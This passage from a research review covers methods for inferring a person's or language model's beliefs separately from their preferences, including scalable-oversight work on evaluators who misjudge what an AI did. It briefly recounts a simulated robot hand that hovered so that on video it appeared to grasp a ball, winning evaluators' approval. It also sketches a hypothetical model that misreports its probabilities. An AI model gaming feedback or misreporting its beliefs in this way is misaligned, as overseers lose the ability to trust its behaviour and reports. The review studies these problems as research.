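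|---|---|---|---|
| Collected reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advantage, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped return does at least as well as the alternatives in every row. But no method works for people who judge by regret and have false beliefs. This is a serious gap, given the evidence Knox and colleagues cite that people judge by regret. A commuter who judges by regret would give the back road a lower rating even after watching the car arrive in 20 minutes. Researchers could test whether people judge this way by showing them complete clips with surprising endings and checking whether their preferences depend on the ending or the decision.

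If the ending does sway the commuter, she may also learn from it. Her $V$ would then change after she sees the car arrive early, but $V$ is fixed in the model. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling a person who is uncertain about the dynamics and updates her beliefs while watching, but leave this for later work.

They also assume that people see everything their reward depends on. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study comparisons in which part of the state is hidden, such as what a user of a chatbot really wants. The learner estimates the hidden state with an imperfect model, whereas the preferences follow the estimates that a correct model would give. For a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, the error in the weights is at most about

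$$\frac{C_1}{\sqrt{N}} + C_2\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. $N$ is the number of comparisons, and $\varepsilon$ is a bound on the average gap between the learner's estimates of the hidden state and the correct ones, when that gap is small. More comparisons shrink only the first term. To halve the second, the learner has to cut $\varepsilon$ to a quarter. $C_1$ can grow exponentially with the length of the clips, so long clips may need a great many comparisons.

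Here the learner holds the false beliefs, but the part of the proof about rewards uses only the gap between two sets of estimates, so it should also apply when the learner is right and the person is slightly wrong. In either case, the model has no separate term to hold the error, as $V$ does in the bootstrapped return, so some of the error can remain in the reward no matter how many comparisons people make. Zolnouri and Cayci also require the hidden state to change randomly enough for old mistakes to fade, and they acknowledge that this condition can be too strict for nearly deterministic systems.

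| Condition | What it identifies | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Known beliefs and an anchor action | The reward of every action | If the assumed beliefs are wrong, the reward absorbs the difference |
| Known rewards | How much better the person expects one action to turn out than another; full beliefs only with further restrictions | Other motives, such as a sore shoulder, look like beliefs |
| Reward depends only on the state, and choices connect all states | The reward, up to a constant | The reward absorbs errors that affect all actions in a state equally; other errors often leave no reward that fits |
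| Last step before a known deadline | Differences in reward between actions in the same state, whatever the person believes about later steps | The person doesn't know that the end has come, or misjudges the immediate result |
| Same reward in sufficiently different environments | The reward, up to a constant, and also its scale if choice is softened | The person makes the same error in each environment, or part of the reward affects no decision |
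| Comparisons of clips by bootstrapped return | The reward, up to a constant, and the person's estimate of what follows | People judge by regret, believe in traps, or change their minds while watching |
| Comparisons with a slightly wrong model of a hidden state | The reward weights, up to a limited error | More comparisons don't remove the part of the error that comes from the model |

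## Attempts to infer beliefs and preferences together

Suppose the commuter takes the back road only when the main road would take more than 40 minutes. Her choices then show that the time she expects the back road to take, plus her dislike of it measured in minutes, adds up to 40. A method can get this sum right, and so predict every trip, while splitting it wrongly between belief and dislike. Researchers can check the split only if they know the right answer, so most simulate a demonstrator whose beliefs and reward they have chosen. With real people or language models, they can usually check only the predictions.

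### Learning beliefs where the reward is known

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first watch someone perform tasks with known rewards, such as reaching a marked target, and infer what the person thinks the controls do. They then use these beliefs to infer the reward in new tasks. This works if the person's beliefs stay the same across tasks.

The method assumes that people are more likely to choose actions they value more highly. It fits separate action values $Q_i$ for each task $i$, but a single set of believed transition probabilities $\tilde P$ for all tasks. It looks for the values and beliefs that make the observed actions most likely while satisfying each task's Bellman equation as nearly as possible. It needs more than one task because, if someone only ever heads for one target, the method may infer that they believe their actions lead straight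 to it. Tasks with different targets help to rule this out.

In one simulation by Reddy and colleagues, a user on a 7 by 7 grid had the four direction buttons mixed up. The inferred beliefs became more accurate with more targets. In another simulation, the arrow keys controlled acceleration, but the user thought that they controlled velocity and that inertia did not exist. The method correctly inferred both beliefs.

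They then tried to infer rewards from the user with the mixed-up buttons. A standard method that assumed the user knew what the buttons did failed, but the same method learned accurate rewards once it used the inferred beliefs. A variant that estimated rewards and beliefs together beat random guessing but did much worse than the two-step method. Because the researchers knew the user's true beliefs and reward, the results show that the two-step method separated beliefs from rewards and didn't just predict the user's actions well.

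Reddy and colleagues also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft between two flags. They assumed that everyone wanted to land there safely, and compared 100 possible settings of the game's physics. The players' actions made the most sense if the game ran more slowly than it did. An assistance program then worked out where each action would have taken the craft in the slower game, and chose the action that would take it there in the real one. With this help, players landed much more often and crashed much less.

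Nobody knows what these players actually believed. A player who knows the game's real speed but can't decide fast enough might act the same way, and the inferred beliefs would then reflect slow decisions rather than what the player believes. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because planning is hard. The assistance can work under either explanation, so its success doesn't show which is right.

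### Learning the whole way a person plans

False beliefs are only one reason people choose badly. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) try to learn the demonstrator's entire planning procedure with a neural network that imitates planning. Their 12 simulated demonstrators move through 14-by-14 mazes. Some plan only a few steps ahead, some give in to small rewards nearby, and some overestimate or underestimate the chance of slipping sideways. Half of the 12 also choose with some randomness.

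One version of the method learns the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then infers the rewards behind 1,000 others. A second version has no known rewards and assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together. To score an inferred reward, Shah and colleagues plan optimally with it and measure how much of the maximum true reward the resulting plan earns.

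Averaged over all the demonstrators, the two versions achieved 89.5 and 86.4 per cent of the maximum reward. The same network achieved 67.0 per cent under the assumption that demonstrators were optimal and 79.7 per cent under the assumption that they were Boltzmann-rational. Learning the biases therefore helped, but using an approximate planner reduced the reward. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact model of the demonstrator's planning led to 98.1 per cent, compared with about 87 per cent for the learned planner. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the gain from learning biases.

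That conclusion depends on the demonstrator. The learned planner did better overall, as the exact planner averaged 71.9 per cent across all 12 demonstrators and earned only 8.7 per cent when the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational. An exact planner with the wrong assumption about noise can do far worse than an approximate one that has learned how the demonstrator chooses.

The mazes are also an easy test of whether a method can handle false beliefs. When the demonstrator underestimated the risk of slipping but otherwise chose well, the exact planner still earned 97.5 per cent without accounting for the error. Such a demonstrator still usually ends up on the best square. A planner that correctly identifies that square can go there and stay, even if the other inferred rewards are wrong.

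Shah and colleagues also measured how well each inferred planner and reward predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator:

| Method | Actions predicted in new mazes | Maximum reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting from an optimal planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
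| Planner and rewards learned together, without that start | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The last method predicted the most actions correctly but inferred an almost useless reward. Without the optimal starting point, nothing in the training favours a planner that seeks reward over one that avoids it, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described. Several actions are often equally good, and the exact planner may favour a different one from the demonstrator, so its low accuracy is less worrying than it looks. Even so, a method can predict behaviour well in situations it has never seen and still be wrong about what the demonstrator wants.

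### Fitting beliefs and rewards at the same time

Fitting beliefs and preferences together is easier when only a few numbers are unknown. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) simulates an animal looking for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and coloured lights give unreliable hints about whether a box is full. The animal can wait, travel between the boxes or press a button to open one.

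The animal knows how the task works but has some of the numbers wrong. For example, it thinks food appears in the first box with probability 0.2 per step, but the true probability is 0.15. The method is given the structure of the task, everything the animal saw, and the value of food, which is 1. From 5,000 steps of behaviour, it estimates the numbers the animal assumes together with the animal's costs for pressing and travelling. The same few numbers have to explain every choice, after every sequence of lights and empty boxes, which limits how much the cost estimates can absorb an error in the beliefs.

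The estimates came close to the true values, but the remaining errors seem to have partly cancelled. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that expects food to appear more often and disappear less often, and a higher penalty for pressing the button offsets this. It is unclear which agent they mean, but the description fits the estimated agent better than the original, which assumed that food disappears more often than it does. When they simulated a second animal using the estimates, it pressed, travelled and waited about as often as the first, so this comparison couldn't reveal the errors. Wu and colleagues expect more data to reduce them.

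Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead add a prior assumption that the demonstrator's model of the world is accurate. Their method chooses the reward and the believed dynamics $\tilde P$ that maximize the average, over the recorded steps, of

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda \log \tilde P(s' \mid s,a).$$

The first term is higher when the reward and beliefs explain the demonstrator's actions. The second is higher when the beliefs predict what happened next, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Wei and colleagues note that without a restriction like this, one can't distinguish a truly high reward from falsely optimistic beliefs.

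An experiment on a 5 by 5 grid with the goal in one corner shows the effect. With a $\lambda$ of 0.001, the method often inferred that the demonstrator believed in diagonal moves towards the goal, which the grid doesn't allow. It also placed high rewards on squares far from the goal. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5 or 10, it inferred such moves less often and placed the high rewards closer to the goal. But the demonstrator knew the grid's real rules, so the experiment shows that a true assumption helps. It doesn't show that the method can discover a false belief.

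For the commuter, the same assumption would again lead to a dislike worth 20 minutes, for any positive $\lambda$, because the prior favours the true travel time of 20 minutes and doesn't penalise any dislike. If the prior also penalised strong dislikes, so that the method minimised the square of her error plus the square of her dislike, the same choices would lead to the conclusion that she expects 30 minutes and has a dislike worth 10.

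Wei and colleagues also tested their methods on simulated running and hopping robots, where one of their two algorithms had the best result in six of nine settings. These scores measure how well the robots moved, not whether the method recovered anyone's beliefs. Outside the recorded data, the method deliberately makes $\tilde P$ pessimistic about the learner's own actions. This helps the learner avoid relying on a faulty model, but the expert may not share this pessimism. Wei and colleagues leave biased demonstrators to future work.

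### Evaluators who misjudge what an AI system did

People who rate an AI system's behaviour can be wrong about what it did, even after watching it. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered in front of the ball but appeared on video to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what evaluators believe they saw. A learner with such a model can attribute their approval to the grasp they believed they saw rather than to hovering.

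In their theory, an evaluator cares about certain features of behaviour and gives each feature $j$ a value $R_j$. Let $f_j(\xi)$ be how strongly behaviour $\xi$ really has that feature, and $b_j(o)$ how strongly the evaluator believes it is present after seeing observation $o$. The true value of the behaviour and the evaluator's rating are

$$G(\xi) = \sum_j f_j(\xi)\,R_j, \qquad G_{\text{rated}}(o) = \sum_j b_j(o)\,R_j.$$

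The learner knows $f$, $b$ and the ratings, and has to work out $G$. The ratings can leave $G$ ambiguous because some changes to the values don't affect them. If $R'$ satisfies $\sum_j b_j(o)R'_j = 0$ for every observation $o$, then $R + R'$ leads to the same ratings as $R$, but adds $\sum_j f_j(\xi)R'_j$ to the value of behaviour $\xi$. The ratings determine $G$ if and only if this sum is zero for every possible behaviour and every such $R'$ that the learner can't rule out in advance. Lang and Forré call the belief model complete in that case. A sufficient condition is that each list of true features $f(\xi)$ is a weighted sum of the lists $b(o)$ that the evaluator believed.

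In one example, an evaluator rates code. The features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One program is valid but has a vulnerability that she misses. If she sees no vulnerability in any of the other programs either, the learner can't infer from her ratings how she values vulnerabilities, or even rule out that she likes them. Adding a program in which she does notice one removes the ambiguity.

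Suppose she rates the first program 2 because it seems valid, and rates an equally valid program with a visible vulnerability −3. A learner that knows what she noticed can infer that a vulnerability is worth −5 to her and lower the first program's score from 2 to −3. A learner that knows validity is worth 2 to her, but assumes she notices everything, would conclude from her first rating that vulnerabilities don't matter to her.

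This separates beliefs from values only because the learner already knows the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré point out that the definitions even allow a model with a single feature, "goodness". Anyone who knew how much goodness each behaviour really had would already know the values, so the theory helps only if the belief model is easier to learn than the values.

They also show that the learner can use a substitute for the true belief model, as long as the substitute is complete and can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model can. They suggest building one from a large AI model's internal representations. A more flexible substitute is more likely to cover the true model, but it can also leave more ambiguity. The work is theoretical, so it doesn't establish whether such a substitute would match real evaluators.

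### Asking language models what they believe

Researchers can ask a language model for a probability, then give it the same case in a fresh conversation and ask for a decision. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the stated probability could be the belief behind the decision, without assuming a particular utility function.

If the stated probability contains everything the model knows about whether a patient is ill, the decision should add no further information. In symbols, the decision $A$ and the true condition $\theta$ should be independent given the stated probability $p$:

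$$A \perp \theta \mid p.$$

Suppose a model states a 30 per cent chance of disease for each of 100 patients. It diagnoses the disease in 50 of them, of whom 20 are ill. Of the 50 it does not diagnose, 10 are ill. The model's decisions partly distinguish the ill from the healthy even though its stated probability is the same for everyone, so it must have used information not reflected in that probability.

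Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5 on four diagnosis tasks, with 200 cases per task and each case repeated five times. The models could diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the independence test. To see how much this mattered, the researchers predicted the patients' true conditions from the models' stated probabilities, with and without the decisions. Adding the decisions reduced the average squared error by about 15 per cent for Llama and 5 to 6 per cent for the others. In several combinations, it made no measurable difference.

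A second test checked whether decisions shift towards those that suit an ill patient as the stated probability of illness rises. Nine combinations clearly passed and one, Llama on children with fever, failed. Results for the other six were consistent with decisions never shifting the wrong way, but didn't show a clear shift at every step.

The independence test requires the model's utility to depend only on its decision and on whether the patient is ill, not directly on the evidence. Without this restriction, any behaviour could be explained without beliefs by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the model decides in each case and 0 to anything else. But the restriction can also cause the test to misclassify a preference as a belief. Suppose a model defers more often for elderly patients because its utility function penalises mistakes about them more heavily. If its stated probabilities understate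 how often elderly patients are ill, its deferrals will help predict illness, and the test will count the preference as a belief missing from those probabilities.

Yamin and colleagues prove that passing both tests wouldn't show that the stated probabilities are the model's beliefs either, only that some nearly rational agent with those beliefs could have produced the same data. For example, suppose a model diagnoses a disease when it thinks the probability is above 40 per cent, but always states half of what it thinks. Its stated probabilities still rank the patients correctly and leave out no information, so it can pass. The false reports would then distort the utility that an observer infers. The observer would see a threshold of 20 per cent and conclude that the model treats a missed disease as 4 times as bad as a false alarm, when the true ratio is 1.5.

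### Fitting preferences and planning limits in games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, infer what language models want from how they play three games. In one, players contribute to a public good. In another, they contribute to avert a possible loss, and in the third they share a resource that can run out. Apart from its scale, the utility function is

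$$U = w_1\big(w_2 Y + (1-w_2)X\big) + w_4 E - w_3\,|X-Y|,$$

where $X$ is the model's own money, $Y$ is its partner's and $E$ is an environmental outcome. The weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ express, in that order, how much the model cares about money, the partner's share of it, inequality and the environment. Five more numbers describe how it chooses: how heavily it discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, how closely it follows its own valuations, whether it tends to repeat actions, and how often it picks at random.

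Games of different lengths help separate these two groups of numbers. Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.4 to that player and 0.8 to the partner, and the partner copies the player's previous contribution. In the first of two rounds, a selfish player who looks ahead contributes, because each token returns 0.4 immediately and 0.8 when the partner copies it, for a total of 1.2. A short-sighted player who cares equally about both players' money also contributes. In the last round, looking ahead no longer matters, so the selfish player stops while the short-sighted player continues. Similarly, in Cao and colleagues' result, beliefs about the future did not matter at the last step before a deadline.

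Abels and colleagues assume that the model acts on the partner's rule as stated in the prompt, so their method does not infer the model's beliefs about the partner. A selfish model that looks ahead but doesn't believe that the partner will copy it would keep its tokens in both rounds, and the method would classify it as short-sighted. The estimated planning limits would absorb the false belief, while the preference weights could still be right.

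The combined model predicted choices in new situations better than versions that assumed perfect planning or left out some of the other limits. Models fitted in one game also helped predict choices in the others. By contrast, preferences estimated from 15 separate choice tests, ten established and five new, didn't consistently predict how the models played.

Transfer between such different games is better evidence than a good fit in one, because a wrong combination of preferences and planning limits that fits one game may fail in the next. Abels and colleagues' model also can't favor an action for having a lower value, which rules out the kind of reversal that ruined Shah and colleagues' joint training. But if a language model misunderstands its partners in the same way in every game, the resulting error could transfer too.

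Researchers can also check inferred preferences by telling a language model what to value. Abels and colleagues gave three language models 24 profiles, including one that told the model to care only about its own money. The inferred weights broadly matched the instructions but differed from them in ways that depended on the language model and the game. Where they differed, the language model may not have followed its instructions, or the method may have estimated its preferences wrongly.

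Preferences themselves may also change with the situation. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 language models choose between investments. The prompt stated each investment's expected return and risk, which left little room for different beliefs about them. The models' rankings were fairly stable, but changing the order of the options or adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another.
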